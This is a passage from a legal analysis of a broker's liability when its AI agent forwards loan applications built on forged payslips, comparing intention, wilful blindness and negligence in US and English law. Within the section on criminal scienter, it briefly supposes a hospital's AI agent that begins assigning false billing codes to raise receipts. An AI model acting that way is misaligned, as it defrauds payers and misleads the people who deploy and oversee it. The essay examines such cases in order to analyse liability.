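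A lender suing the broker for aiding a fraud would usually rely on state law. State courts decide what that law requires, and they might find *Cox* persuasive but are not bound by it. *Taamneh* is a closer guide because the court drew on the general law of aiding and abetting in both crime and tort. Even so, the court was interpreting a federal terrorism statute, and Justice Jackson warned in a separate opinion that its principles "do not necessarily translate to other contexts".

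It is also unclear whether a civil claim for aiding a wrong requires intention. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, a person is liable if they know that someone else's conduct breaches a duty and give substantial assistance or encouragement. Boyden (2025) argued in a brief filed in *Cox* that the required mental state is knowledge. Sotomayor reads the court's recent decisions as requiring an intention to help the wrong succeed, which knowledge can sometimes prove. Trial courts have not settled the matter either. According to the law firm Freshfields' *What Exactly Is Aiding and Abetting Anyway*, they have applied *Taamneh* differently depending on whether the claimant alleges active misconduct or a passive failure to act. A lender's lawyer would therefore stress that the broker's agent sent the false application, while the broker's lawyer would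 describe the same events as a failure to check.

### Rytr and the tool that wrote reviews

The closest American dispute about an AI product involved fake reviews. Rytr sold an AI writing assistant with 43 "use cases", from emails to story plots, one of which produced testimonials and reviews. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, issued a complaint in 2024. According to the *Complaint*, a user who typed in little more than "dog shampoo" received a review written as if by a delighted dog owner whose pet now had a shinier coat. Twenty-four subscribers had generated more than 10,000 reviews each. One produced over 39,200 in a month for "replica" designer handbags and watches.

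Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. The FTC's main charge was that Rytr violated it by giving subscribers the "means and instrumentalities" to deceive. The FTC did not allege that Rytr itself had deceived any consumer. It also charged that the service was an unfair practice. Rytr settled, and the final order of December 2024 banned it from offering any service for generating reviews.

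The theory dates to a 1922 Supreme Court case about a manufacturer that falsely labelled its clothing as wool. The manufacturer argued that it had deceived nobody because the retailers knew the labels were false, but the court held it responsible for giving retailers the means to defraud their customers. Ferguson (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, objected that a false label is deceptive in itself, whereas a writing tool can produce an honest review as easily as a false one. He argued that under the FTC's theory, the makers of pencils, paper and printers would also be breaking the law.

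Much of the disagreement was about what people used the tool for. Consumer Reports (2024), a consumer organisation, told the FTC that misleading and fraudulent reviews were by far its most likely use. Ferguson accepted that the case might have been sound if the tool had no real legitimate use, but thought the FTC had not shown this. The complaint did not identify any published review generated by Rytr. That is a serious gap in the evidence, although it is hard to think of an honest reason to need 39,200 reviews of replica goods in a month.

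After Ferguson became chairman, the FTC voted two to none to set the order aside, as Bloomberg Law's *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation* (2025) reported on 22 December 2025. The FTC explained in its *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* that the complaint had never described a violation of Section 5 and that the ban unduly burdened AI innovation, contrary to the Trump administration's AI policy.

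The FTC's order and Ferguson's dissent both accept that a supplier is liable under Section 5, even without intending to help, if it "knows, or has reason to know" that the particular customer will use the product to deceive. Ferguson's example is a clockmaker that licensed its famous trademark, learned that the licensee was using it to mislead buyers, and did nothing. The clockmaker was liable even though it hadn't wanted anyone to be misled. "Reason to know" is an even lower standard than actual knowledge, so the officials who sided with Rytr would hold a deployer liable in cases where the intention-only view would not.

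The broker's position also differed from Rytr's, and was more favourable, because the broker's agent repeated a lie that somebody had told it, while Rytr's software, by the FTC's account, made up the false details itself.

### The payslips under this view

In Variant A, where the forgery is flawless, the broker is not liable. Its agent helped the fraud, but nobody at the broker knew about it, let alone wanted it to succeed.

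The result is the same in Variant B, where the agent logs the tax mismatch and nobody reads the log. Even if a court treated the broker as knowing everything in its logs, the broker would know only that some tax figures were inconsistent, which could mean forgery or a mistake by the employer's payroll department. That knowledge is far from the certainty in Sotomayor's gun example, and further still from a wish to see the lender cheated.

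Variant C is harder because the staff respond to suspect applications from one source by switching off a check, so the broker cannot easily describe its conduct as mere inaction. But they did it to speed up approvals for everyone. A commission on each funded loan would give the broker a financial interest in the forgeries getting through, but that would not prove intention. Mexico alleged that the gun manufacturers kept supplying dealers they knew to be breaking the law to increase their own profits, and it still lost. On the facts given, the broker is probably not liable under this view, although a prosecutor might argue wilful blindness instead.

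The answer could be different if the staff had switched the check off only for the suspect source, or told that source which tax figures the check looked for. That would have been special help, and a jury could reasonably conclude from it that they meant the forgeries to get through.

### The customer everyone knows is a forger

Critics can point to a broker whose staff know that one customer forges payslips. They don't encourage the customer or offer any favours, and they charge the usual fee. If the law required proof that the broker wanted the frauds to succeed, the broker could serve this customer indefinitely and defend itself by saying it was indifferent. Sotomayor makes the same complaint about *Cox*, writing that the majority's rule lets providers sell a connection to "every single infringer who wants one". According to the court's official summary of *Smith & Wesson*, it is "far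 from clear" that selling to known rogue dealers could ever, on its own, count as aiding and abetting. *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), a comment on the case in the *Harvard Law Review*, objects that companies have no incentive to reduce the harm they cause to outsiders when the harmful activity is profitable.

Defenders of the view can reply that indifference becomes hard to believe when the help is specific, prolonged and beyond ordinary service. Their best example is *Direct Sales* (1943), a conspiracy case that the court now also uses to illustrate aiding and abetting. A mail-order pharmacy sold a small-town doctor 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain morphine tablets a month, when a typical physician bought 400 quarter-grain tablets a year. That is at least 300 times the usual quantity of the drug. The pharmacy offered special discounts, used high-pressure sales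 methods and carried on after warnings from law enforcement. The court held that this was enough to show that it had joined in the doctor's crime. A broker would be in a similar position if it gave a bulk discount to a customer it knew was a forger, let the uploads through and carried on after a lender complained.

Unlike Cox, which carried its subscribers' data, the broker prepares an application and submits it to a lender. If its staff know that the salary is false and let the agent send the form anyway, the broker may have committed fraud itself, and a prosecutor may not need to prove that it helped somebody else's. In England, it could face the same charge of false representation as the user, with its commission as the intended gain. The objection is therefore stronger for deployers whose agents only relay a user's own messages.

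For those deployers, the answer depends on what a court accepts as proof of intention. If the court followed the *Cox* majority and accepted only inducement or a tailored service, the deployer could keep serving a known forger. If it followed Sotomayor and inferred intention from near-certain knowledge of a specific fraud, the deployer would have to stop serving the forger or risk liability. The second approach answers the objection, but only by making liability depend mostly on knowledge instead of intention.

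## The view that knowledge or wilful blindness is enough

On the knowledge view, the broker is liable regardless of its aims if it knew that an application relied on forged payslips and sent it to the lender anyway. It is also liable if it strongly suspected a forgery and deliberately avoided confirming it, but not if it was merely careless.

A clerk who knows that a salary is invented and submits the form has taken part in the fraud, even if the clerk only wanted to clear the day's queue. The lender loses the same $20,000 whether the clerk was malicious or indifferent, and the clerk could have prevented the loss by not submitting the form. Under this rule, the broker that passes on 10,000 applications, including 100 frauds it hasn't identified, has to refuse only the forgeries it knows about and can keep serving everyone else.

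If only knowledge counted, however, a business could avoid liability by deliberately not finding out. English judges regard that as dishonest. Solicitors Journal's *Wilful blindness* quotes Lord Nicholls, who wrote that an honest person does not "deliberately close his eyes and ears, or deliberately not ask questions" for fear of learning something unwelcome, and then go ahead regardless.

### The American test

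The classic American case is the Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Jewell* (1976). A stranger in a Tijuana bar offered Jewell $100 to drive a car into the United States. The car had 110 pounds of marijuana in a secret compartment. Jewell denied knowing about the drugs, and there was evidence that he knew of the compartment but had deliberately avoided finding out what was in it. The trial judge told the jury that it could convict if Jewell's ignorance was entirely the result of a "conscious purpose to avoid learning the truth".

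The appeals court upheld the conviction by a majority. It reasoned that deliberate ignorance is as culpable as knowledge, and that in ordinary speech people "know" things they are not absolutely certain of. It also expected drug traffickers to exploit any rule that made deliberate ignorance a defence.

Anthony Kennedy, then an appeals judge, dissented with three colleagues. He pointed out that the instruction did not require Jewell to have been aware of a high probability that the car contained drugs. A child whose mother hands over a gift-wrapped package in Mexico may decide to take it home without learning what is inside, but that does not make the child a smuggler. Kennedy also wanted the jury told that it could not convict a defendant who actually believed there were no drugs.

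Both safeguards come from section 2.02(7) of the *Model Penal Code*. Under that provision, a person knows that a fact exists if they are aware of a high probability that it does, unless they actually believe that it does not. This applies whether or not the person took any steps to stay ignorant.

The Supreme Court set its own test in a dispute over kitchen appliances, the US Supreme Court's *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S. A.* (2011). Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, bought a deep fryer made by the French company SEB and copied everything except its cosmetic features. The fryer it bought was a model for foreign markets, which carried no US patent markings. Pentalpha then hired a lawyer to check whether its design infringed any patents, but did not mention that the design was a copy, and the lawyer missed SEB's patent. SEB sued Pentalpha for inducing American retailers to infringe,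 which requires knowledge of the infringement. Justice Alito, writing for eight justices, held that wilful blindness could stand in for that knowledge if two conditions were met:

1. The defendant subjectively believes that there is a high probability that a fact exists.
2. The defendant takes deliberate actions to avoid learning of that fact.

Pentalpha met both requirements. The court could think of no reason for Pentalpha to hide the copying from its own lawyer except to claim ignorance later. It rejected the lower court's looser test, "deliberate indifference" to a known risk, because that test required neither a high probability nor an active effort to avoid the truth. *Global-Tech* was a civil patent case, but the Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement* (2011) notes that its standard could apply to every federal crime that requires knowledge.

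The Code and the Supreme Court would treat some people differently. A clerk might be 80% sure that a set of payslips is forged and submit them without trying to find out or to avoid finding out. The Code would treat the clerk as knowing that they are forged. Under *Global-Tech*, a prosecutor would also have to prove that the clerk deliberately acted to avoid finding out, for example by cancelling a planned call to the employer. In practice the gap may be narrower, because one of the appeals court decisions that Alito cites in support treats an intentional failure to investigate as enough.

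*4.9 Deliberate Ignorance*, a Ninth Circuit model instruction that juries in the western states may hear, combines these elements. It requires the defendant to have been aware of a high probability that the fact was true and to have deliberately avoided learning the truth. Jurors may not find knowledge if the defendant actually believed the opposite or was "simply negligent, careless, or foolish". Prosecutors need not prove that the defendant was trying to preserve a defence. But the reason for not looking can still matter, because the commentary allows a judge to tell jurors that someone who failed to investigate out of fear for their own safety did not act deliberately.

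### The English test

English lawyers often speak of "blind-eye knowledge", after Admiral Nelson, who held a telescope to his blind eye at the battle of Copenhagen to avoid seeing what he knew was there. The leading authority is the House of Lords' decision in *Manifest Shipping Company Ltd v Uni-Polaris Shipping Company Ltd (Star Sea)* (2001). The case note *Manifest Shipping Co Ltd v Uni-Polaris Shipping Co Ltd and Others* records that Lord Scott required a suspicion that certain facts may exist and a decision not to take any step to confirm them. The *Star Sea* had caught fire in 1990, and the master's use of the carbon dioxide system failed to put the fire out. The insurers argued that the owners had turned a blind eye to the master's incompetence and to defective dampers. They lost because nobody whose state of mind counted as the owners' had suspected either problem.

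In *Stanford International Bank v. HSBC* (2021), the Court of Appeal said that under Lord Scott's test the suspicion must be firmly grounded and targeted on specific facts, and the person must decide not to ask questions in order to avoid confirming them. Stanford's bank was a Ponzi scheme that held several accounts at HSBC. The liquidators alleged that HSBC had let a culture develop in which employees missed or ignored red flags, but they could not name an employee who had suspected the fraud and chosen not to ask about it.

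The Court of Appeal refused to let the dishonesty claim go to trial. It held that even gross negligence cannot amount to dishonesty, and that a company of any size has blind-eye knowledge only if a human being within it does. The lower court judge had said, "Simply being very bad at what you should be doing is not dishonesty." The liquidators' separate negligence claim did not depend on anyone having suspected anything, but it mostly failed for lack of a recoverable loss.

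Claimants do better when they can identify the person responsible. A note by the barristers' chambers 7KBW, *Group Seven Ltd v Notable Services LLP*, describes a 2019 appeal over the theft and laundering of €100 million. Martin Landman, a member of a law firm, had helped the fraudster move the money through the firm's client account, and the court held both Landman and the firm liable for dishonest assistance. Hong Kong courts use the same test. A judgment quoted in Mondaq's *Hong Kong Court Considers Tests for Dishonesty and Blind Eye Knowledge* distinguishes a person who avoids questions because they suspect the answer from "an honest blunderer or a stupid man".

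Dishonest assistance concerns breaches of trust and similar duties, so it does not fit an ordinary loan fraud well. Section 213 of the Insolvency Act is more promising, at least where the forger is a company. It lets a liquidator recover money from people who knowingly took part in a company's fraudulent business. *Bilta v Tradition* concerned companies that traded carbon credits and left enormous unpaid VAT bills. In May 2025, the UK Supreme Court held in that case that the section covers outsiders as well as managers (Exchange Chambers, *Bilta (UK) Ltd v Tradition Financial Services Ltd*, 2025). Lui (2025), in *Fraudulent Trading and Limitation in Dissolved Companies*, adds that wilful blindness to the fraudulent purpose is enough. If a sham employer borrowed money on forged accounts and then went into liquidation, its liquidator might be able to pursue a broker that had knowingly helped.

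A clerk who sends a lender an application with forged payslips is wilfully blind if they think the payslips are probably forged and hang up on the employer before hearing the answer. The clerk is reckless rather than wilfully blind if they see a real chance of forgery but submit the application anyway because the office is busy, and negligent at most if they never notice that the figures are absurd. The lender receives the same false application in all three cases, so a court can distinguish them only by evidence of what the clerk thought and why they did not check.

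### Whether wilful ignorance is as bad as knowledge

The traditional justification for all these tests is that avoiding the truth is as blameworthy as knowing it. Philosophers call this the equal culpability thesis. Kennedy, by then a Supreme Court justice, disputed it in his dissent in *Global-Tech*, 35 years after *Jewell*. He compared a lawyer who knowingly helps a client lie in court with one who avoids learning that a client, accused of a shooting, is lying. It is not obvious that they are equally bad, because a defence lawyer may have respectable reasons for not asking some questions. Kennedy cites work by David Luban suggesting that culpability depends on a person's reasons for staying ignorant.

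Brokers' reasons for not checking a document could also affect how blameworthy they are. Suppose a clerk suspects a forgery but does not ring the customer's employer, because the customer has asked that nobody at work learn about their debts. That clerk seems less blameworthy than one who does not ring for fear of losing a commission, although both may have deliberately avoided the truth.

Larry Alexander and Kimberly Ferzan, whom Kennedy also cites, warn against forcing cases of wilful blindness into the category of knowledge. On their approach, culpability depends on the risk a person believes they are imposing and whether their reasons justify it. A clerk who is certain of the forgery exposes the lender to a loss of $20,000, while a clerk who is 80% sure exposes it to an expected loss of $16,000. If both do it for the same commission, the second clerk is a little less culpable. Hanging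 up on the employer does not make a clerk more culpable, though it can be evidence of what the clerk believed.

Alexander Sarch, a philosopher of law, defends a narrower version of the thesis in *Criminally Ignorant* (2019). He accepts that wilful ignorance is not always as culpable as knowledge. But he argues that a wilfully ignorant person is usually reckless already, and has also breached a duty to become reasonably well informed before acting. If that breach is serious enough, the recklessness and the breach together are as culpable as knowledge. This reasoning plausibly covers a clerk who could settle the matter with a two-minute phone call but refuses in order to keep a commission. It is weaker for a clerk who would need three days and the customer's private correspondence.

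One objection is that this counts the same fault twice. An ordinary reckless clerk also goes ahead without checking, and that is part of why recklessness is wrong. Sarch's defenders can answer that taking a risk is different from refusing an easy way to remove it. This answer is convincing where checking is easy, but the legal tests are broader than that justification because neither *Global-Tech* nor the *Model Penal Code* makes ease of checking a separate condition. A court applying either could therefore treat as knowledge some ignorance that Sarch would regard as less culpable.

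Kennedy had a further objection that would apply even if the thesis were true. He argued that when a legislature makes knowledge an element of a crime, judges should not substitute another state of mind just because they think it equally bad. The *Jewell* majority thought this argument assumed its own conclusion, since the dispute was over what "knowingly" meant. The *Model Penal Code* avoids much of the problem by including awareness of a high probability that a fact exists in its definition of knowledge.

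The dispute matters most in criminal law, where a conviction is supposed to reflect blame. A lender suing for its $20,000 needs a reason for the broker to bear the loss, and the broker's deliberate avoidance of the truth may be one even if it was slightly less blameworthy than knowledge. Kennedy thought retribution had no place in a patent case and would have kept wilful blindness out of it for that reason. Alito replied that he saw no reason to protect people who take deliberate steps to stay ignorant of the rights they are helping others to violate.

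### The False Claims Act and reckless disregard

Congress can settle the argument for a particular statute by defining knowledge more broadly. The False Claims Act penalises anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for government money. The definition in the US Code (2010) covers actual knowledge of the information, deliberate ignorance of whether it is true, and reckless disregard of whether it is true. The government does not have to prove a specific intent to defraud.

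The US Supreme Court's *United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu Inc.* (2023) concerned pharmacies that billed the health programmes Medicare and Medicaid. The programmes often capped payment at a pharmacy's "usual and customary" price. SuperValu and Safeway reported their full retail prices, even though they had long offered customers discounts. Whistleblowers produced evidence that the companies believed they should have reported the discounted prices. An appeals court nevertheless ruled for the companies, because someone else could reasonably have read "usual and customary" the way they claimed to.

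The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, holding that the test is what the defendant thought when it submitted the claim, not what a reasonable person might have thought or what the defendant's lawyers came up with afterwards. In the official summary of *SuperValu*, deliberate ignorance means being aware of a substantial risk that a statement is false and intentionally avoiding steps to confirm it. Reckless disregard means being conscious of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and submitting the claim anyway.

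Both definitions are easier to meet than the test in *Global-Tech*, because a substantial risk can be well below a high probability. Reckless disregard also requires no act of avoidance. Suppose a hospital's AI agent bills Medicare based on documents forged by an outside contractor. If the billing manager thinks there is a one-in-four chance that the documents are false and lets the claims go out, the hospital may be liable even though the manager never tried to stay ignorant. Proof that most managers would have trusted the documents would not help the hospital if its own manager did not trust them.

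*SuperValu* offers less certain protection to a hospital whose staff never noticed an obvious risk, because the whistleblowers' case was that the companies did suspect the truth. The Act also covers only claims on government money, so it would not normally apply to a loan from a private lender. But the court found that the Act's definition largely follows the common law of fraud, which asks whether a person honestly believed what they said. A private lender could try to use that rule against the broker itself, arguing that the broker's agent stated the false salary in an application. The broker would reply that it was only passing on the customer's statement.

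### A suspect file and a suspect customer base

The broker is sure that 1% of its applications contain a forgery, so the chance that any given application contains one is 1 in 100, far below a high probability. In England, the Court of Appeal would call the broker's suspicion untargeted.

The figures change when the staff suspect a particular source. If a source has sent 40 applications and the staff believe that 30 are forged, each has a 75% chance of being false before anyone opens it. *Global-Tech* sets no percentage, but a court could well regard that as a high probability, and the suspicion is about identifiable files. If the staff thought that only 4 of the 40 were forged, they would have a reason to look more closely, but they probably would not be wilfully blind if they didn't.

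In Variant A, the forgery is flawless and nobody suspects anything, so the broker is not liable on this view, even though a call to the employer would have exposed the forgery.

The outcome in Variant B depends on why nobody read the agent's log. If the staff had no time, or did not realise that the agent recorded mismatches, nobody at the broker had the necessary belief. Whether the log itself can count as the broker's knowledge is a separate dispute. The position would change if a manager learned that the log was identifying forgeries and told staff to stop opening it. That manager would have suspected forgery and decided to avoid confirming it, although a court would still ask how specific the suspicion was.

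Even a clerk who read the entry might not know enough. Since a payroll mistake could also explain the mismatch, the clerk might put the chance of forgery at 40%. That is probably too low to meet the test in *Global-Tech*. It might meet the English test if the clerk then decided not to ring the employer for fear of the answer, because English courts require a well-founded suspicion and do not mention a high probability.

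In Variant C, the hardest, the staff believe most applications from the source are forged and switch off the check only because it slows approvals.

| Rule | What the staff must believe | What else the claimant or prosecutor must show | Likely result in Variant C |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Model Penal Code* | High probability of forgery, with no actual belief that the documents are genuine | Nothing about avoidance | The staff know |
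| *Global-Tech* | High probability of forgery | Deliberate actions to avoid learning the truth | Open to argument, because the staff wanted speed |
| English blind-eye knowledge | Well-founded suspicion of specific facts | A decision not to confirm them | Probably not, unless somebody also wanted to avoid the answer |
| False Claims Act, reckless disregard | Substantial and unjustifiable risk that the claim is false | Submission of the claim anyway | Liable, if the claim is for government money |

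Wanting faster approvals is therefore a defence under some rules but irrelevant under others. Internal messages can also defeat this defence. If a manager wrote that the check was "finding too many problems with our best source", a jury could infer that speed was not the only reason.

On a charge of aiding wire fraud, prosecutors can prove wilful blindness instead of proving that the broker knew the payslips were forged, but they must still prove that it meant to help the fraud.

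### Which choices count as avoidance

A deployer makes many decisions that affect what it finds out, usually for ordinary commercial reasons. A decision that was innocent when first made can be wilful blindness if it is made again after somebody has developed a specific suspicion.

Disabling a check is the clearest example of a deliberate action. It counts most heavily against the deployer when the deployer disables the check for one suspect source, or just after the check has started to produce results. Telling the agent not to question documents could have the same effect. A broker might have a decent reason for such an instruction, for example if the agent kept rejecting genuine payslips with an unusual layout, but it would struggle to justify one that named the source its staff were worried about.

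A business that automatically deletes every log after 90 days is not avoiding any particular information. If a manager deletes unread warnings because of what they probably contain, that looks like avoidance. A manager who deletes warnings after reading them already knows what they said, rather than avoiding it. Kennedy observed in *Global-Tech* that an attempt to eliminate evidence of knowledge may justify inferring that the person had it.

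The closest parallel to Pentalpha's conduct would be a broker that hires an outside firm to test how well its agent detects forgeries, but leaves the suspect source out of the sample. The clean report would then be about as unreliable as the opinion Pentalpha got from a lawyer who did not know that the fryer was a copy.

The broker's failure to buy a product that checks applications is probably not wilful blindness. When the broker set up its agent, nobody had a particular application in mind, and *Global-Tech* requires active efforts to avoid the truth. The decision may have been careless, but that is a matter for negligence law. The broker's position would be worse if it had tried a checking product on its own files, seen it flag a third of the applications from one source, and then declined to buy it so that nobody would have to look at them.

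### Why prosecutors may prefer civil statutes

All these tests depend on finding a person who believed or suspected something, and a business that hands more of its work to an agent has fewer such people. Peterson and Nolette (2025), in *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter*, argue that this will make criminal cases hard to bring. ("Scienter" is the legal term for a guilty state of mind.) Both work at a law firm, where Peterson defends companies against government enforcement.

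In their first scenario, a struggling hospital tells an AI agent to maximise its receipts without breaking the law. After several months the agent starts assigning false billing codes, and the government overpays. In the second, a trading firm's agent has learned from an out-of-date copy of federal law and concludes that "spoofing" (placing orders intending to cancel them) is legal. Health care fraud and spoofing can each carry ten years in prison, but no human in either scenario acted knowingly or wilfully.

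Peterson and Nolette find difficulties with each alternative. The managers were negligent at worst, which is not enough for these offences. Constitutional limits make it hard to imprison people for acts they neither committed nor knew about. A company's criminal liability normally depends on the intent of specific employees. Even if a court treated the agent as having intentions, nobody could reliably find out what they were.

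They expect prosecutors to turn to civil statutes, which usually require a less culpable state of mind. Some of these statutes double or treble the damages, so they can still deter. In the longer term, juries may change their idea of what it means to act "knowingly" through an agent, or legislatures may amend some crimes to require only negligence or no mental element at all.

When the input is forged, prosecutors can at least charge the user. Peterson and Nolette also leave out wilful blindness, which could fill part of the gap they describe. If the hospital's managers noticed that receipts had jumped, believed the agent was probably inflating codes and cancelled the next audit to avoid finding out, a prosecutor would have a case under *Global-Tech* without having to attribute a state of mind to the software.

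Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, think the whole difficulty rests on a misunderstanding of intent. In their account, legal intent has never been simply a description of a person's state of mind. Courts infer it, impute it and sometimes invent it to allocate blame and manage risk, so the machine's lack of a mind need not defeat liability. This argument is persuasive for contracts and many civil claims. It is harder to reconcile with *Stanford v. HSBC*, where the court required a dishonest human even in a civil case, and harder still with a prosecution that could carry a prison sentence.

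Ayres and Balkin, in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, warn that making liability depend on intention might shield the use of AI from liability. They would hold the people and companies that use AI agents to objective standards, such as negligence, which do not depend on what anybody believed. Peterson and Nolette think the hospital and the trading firm could well fail such a standard, because they did not train their agents properly or adequately limit what the agents could do alone.

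## The view that a deployer must take reasonable care to check

Negligence is an objective standard of this kind. On this view, the broker is liable if a reasonable broker would have checked the payslips more carefully and that check would have prevented the lender's loss, even if nobody at the broker suspected anything.

The argument starts from the broker's choice to use software that acts on whatever customers upload, when a clerk could have read every payslip before the application went out. The broker presumably chose the software because it is cheaper and faster, and the broker keeps the savings. If some of those savings come from dropping a check that used to protect lenders, it seems fair that the broker should pay when a forgery gets through.

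The broker can also often check more easily than the victim. It deals with the customer directly and can ring the employer before it sends anything. It may notice the same payslip template under three different names, which a lender who receives only one of the three applications cannot. This advantage is smaller over a bank with its own fraud department than over, say, a private landlord who receives a forged reference through a letting agency's software.

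A rule based on knowledge also favours a broker that never opens its agent's log over one that reads the log and hesitates. In negligence, failing to read the log can itself be wrongful.

### What the lender must prove

English and American courts divide a negligence claim into much the same steps:

1. **Duty.** The broker owed the lender a duty to take care.
2. **Breach.** The broker did less than a reasonable broker would have done.
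3. **Causation.** The lender would not have lost the money but for that failure.
4. **Loss.** The loss was foreseeable and of a kind that the law compensates.

The lender's main difficulty is duty. If it can establish one, breach is often easier to show.

American judges sometimes explain breach with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose while its attendant was ashore. Judge Learned Hand wrote that a precaution is due when B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it and L is the size of the loss. In Variant B, suppose the mismatch in the tax figures means a 40% chance of forgery. P × L is then 0.4 × $20,000, or $8,000, far more than the cost of phoning the employer. This assumes that the call would expose the forgery. A check that catches only half of all forgeries is worth half as much.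 English judges weigh the same considerations, usually without the formula.

Reasonable care can also require using technology. Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026) describes an example from the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's Legal Statement of July 2026, in which an auditor fails to use AI to look for fraud in a set of similar transactions too large for people to review. A broker with 10,000 applications a month is in a similar position. The taskforce also thinks that a professional who fails to oversee an AI system's outputs is likely to be negligent, according to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*. That view counts against the broker in Variant B, whose staff never read the log. In Variant C, the broker would have to show that the delay from its check cost more than the frauds the check stopped.

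The outcome in Variant A depends on causation. If reasonable care required only reading the payslips closely, the broker wins, because a flawless forgery would have passed anyway. If it required calling the employer, the lender can show that the call would have stopped the loan. The Australian advice to verify at the source supports the lender, but an industry group's warning does not prove that most competent brokers already do so.

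A broker that kept no records cannot safely rely on the resulting uncertainty because, as A&O Shearman explain, a court may draw inferences in the claimant's favour where the defendant's failure to keep information helped to create it.

The lender may also have been careless, since it too could have rung the employer. Contributory negligence lets a court reduce the damages to reflect the claimant's own fault. If a court put the lender's share of the fault at 40%, the lender would recover $12,000 of its $20,000. This defence can reduce liability for harm but not extinguish it, according to a taskforce passage quoted in Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*.

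### A loss that is only money

If an AI system injured a pedestrian, a court would readily find that somebody owed them a duty of care. Courts are much more reluctant to find a duty when carelessness costs the claimant only money, known as pure economic loss. HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement on liability* reports that, under the January 2026 draft of the Legal Statement, the claimant needs a special relationship with the defendant, in which the defendant assumed responsibility to the claimant.

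The leading English case, *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1963), is close to the loan example. An advertising agency wanted to know whether a client could pay its debts, and the client's bank gave a favourable reference. The client then collapsed. The House of Lords accepted that a bank giving a careless reference could owe a duty to the person relying on it, but the agency lost because the bank had given its reference "without responsibility".

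The broker likewise tells a lender about a customer's finances, knowing which lender will read the application and what the lender will use it to decide. The broker would answer that it only passed on the salary the customer supplied and never vouched for it. Much would depend on the application's wording. "Income verified" would be risky if the broker's agent had verified nothing, while "income as declared by the applicant" commits the broker to very little. A disclaimer would help, but since 1977 English courts have been able to disregard an unreasonable one.

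American states differ on this, but many follow a rule in the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*. Under it, a business that carelessly supplies false information to guide other people's transactions is liable to the limited group it means to inform, if they were justified in relying on the information. A lender chosen by the broker's agent should belong to that group, but it is less certain that the lender was justified in relying on an unverified payslip.

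A contract may make this argument unnecessary. The taskforce expects contracts to settle most disputes within an AI supply chain. If the lender's contract requires the broker to verify income, the lender can sue for breach. Negligence matters more to a victim who has no contract with the deployer, such as the landlord who received the forged reference.

### A criminal between the broker and the loss

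The broker can also blame the forger. English law imposes no general duty to stop other people's crimes, and a deliberate crime often breaks the chain of causation between a careless act and the loss.

A third party's crime does not always relieve a negligent defendant of liability. In *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), the Court of Appeal held a decorator liable for the theft of a customer's jewellery because he had left her front door unlocked when he went out for wallpaper. Under a similar rule in the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a crime does not relieve the defendant if the likelihood of that crime is what made the conduct negligent. A duty to lock the door would be pointless if any theft relieved the decorator of liability. By the same reasoning, a court that found a duty to check for forged payslips could hardly let the forgery defeat the claim. The decorator's duty was easier to establish,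 however, because he was working for the person who lost the jewellery.

The taskforce is more cautious about AI. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) reports that the taskforce compares AI developers and deployers to a knife manufacturer, who knows that some buyers may misuse knives but is not generally liable when a criminal does. The taskforce thinks a developer or deployer is similarly unlikely to be liable for a bad actor's misuse unless the AI was "obviously dangerous" or the company could and should have prevented the misuse. But it thinks developers and deployers are "highly likely" to be liable for harm that an AI system causes by acting autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable.

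A forged payslip has features of both situations, because the user misused the agent but the agent submitted the application without a human decision. Misuse seems the more accurate description, since the agent did what the broker built it to do, using false information. That favours the broker, but not conclusively. The taskforce adds that the more general-purpose the AI, the more extreme the facts must be before liability arises, and an agent that prepares loan applications has a narrow purpose. The broker also had the power to check, but whether it "should have" done so depends again on whether it had a duty to.

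A lender might argue that the broker created a "source of danger" by running the agent without suitable safeguards. The taskforce considers such a claim against a company in the AI supply chain "not impossible" but likely to be rare. A&O Shearman point to *Begum v Maran* (2021), where a shipbroker sold a ship for scrap knowing that it would probably end up in Bangladesh's dangerous shipbreaking yards. The Court of Appeal held that a duty of care was at least arguable, but did not decide that one existed. The argument fits Variant C best, because the staff knew of the danger when they removed the safeguard.

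The trade publication PYMNTS reports that California's AB 316, in effect since 1 January 2026, bars defendants who built, adapted or used an AI system from blaming the harm on the system. A broker in California could still blame the forger.

### When the agent's statement counts as the broker's

The lender could sue over the false salary figure itself instead of the missing check. For negligent misstatement, it must show that the broker made or adopted the statement, or that somebody made it on the broker's behalf. Enyo Law note that there is no English authority on whether an AI system can make a statement on a person's behalf. The taskforce thinks a court would probably treat a chatbot's statements as the business's own if the business presents the chatbot as speaking with its authority. But someone who merely passes on AI output, without any knowledge or belief about it, is probably not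 responsible for its accuracy, according to Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms*.

The draft Legal Statement cited a Canadian decision that held an airline liable for false statements by its website chatbot. That chatbot had supplied the falsehood itself, whereas the broker's agent repeats a customer's lie. HSF Kramer report that the draft also suggested an analogy with a person who passes on information from someone else, which fits the payslip case better. The broker's name on the application makes it easier to treat the form as the broker's statement, but the form may still record only the customer's claim to earn that salary.

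Deceit is a more serious claim, and carelessness is not enough to prove it. The defendant must have made a false statement without believing it, intending somebody to rely on it. In the taskforce's view, a chatbot's false statement can amount to deceit only if the developer or user intended the false output, or was reckless about its truth, and also intended someone to believe it. Recklessness here means having no honest belief that the statement is true. A&O Shearman explain that no human has to read each output, but humans must have been sufficiently involved in the system's parameters, objectives or deployment.

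In Variants A and B, nobody at the broker had that state of mind. In Variant C, staff who think most applications from one source are forged but let the agent keep sending them may well have it. If the lender proved deceit, its damages would also not be reduced for its own carelessness, because English law does not allow contributory negligence as a defence to deceit.

### Failure to prevent fraud

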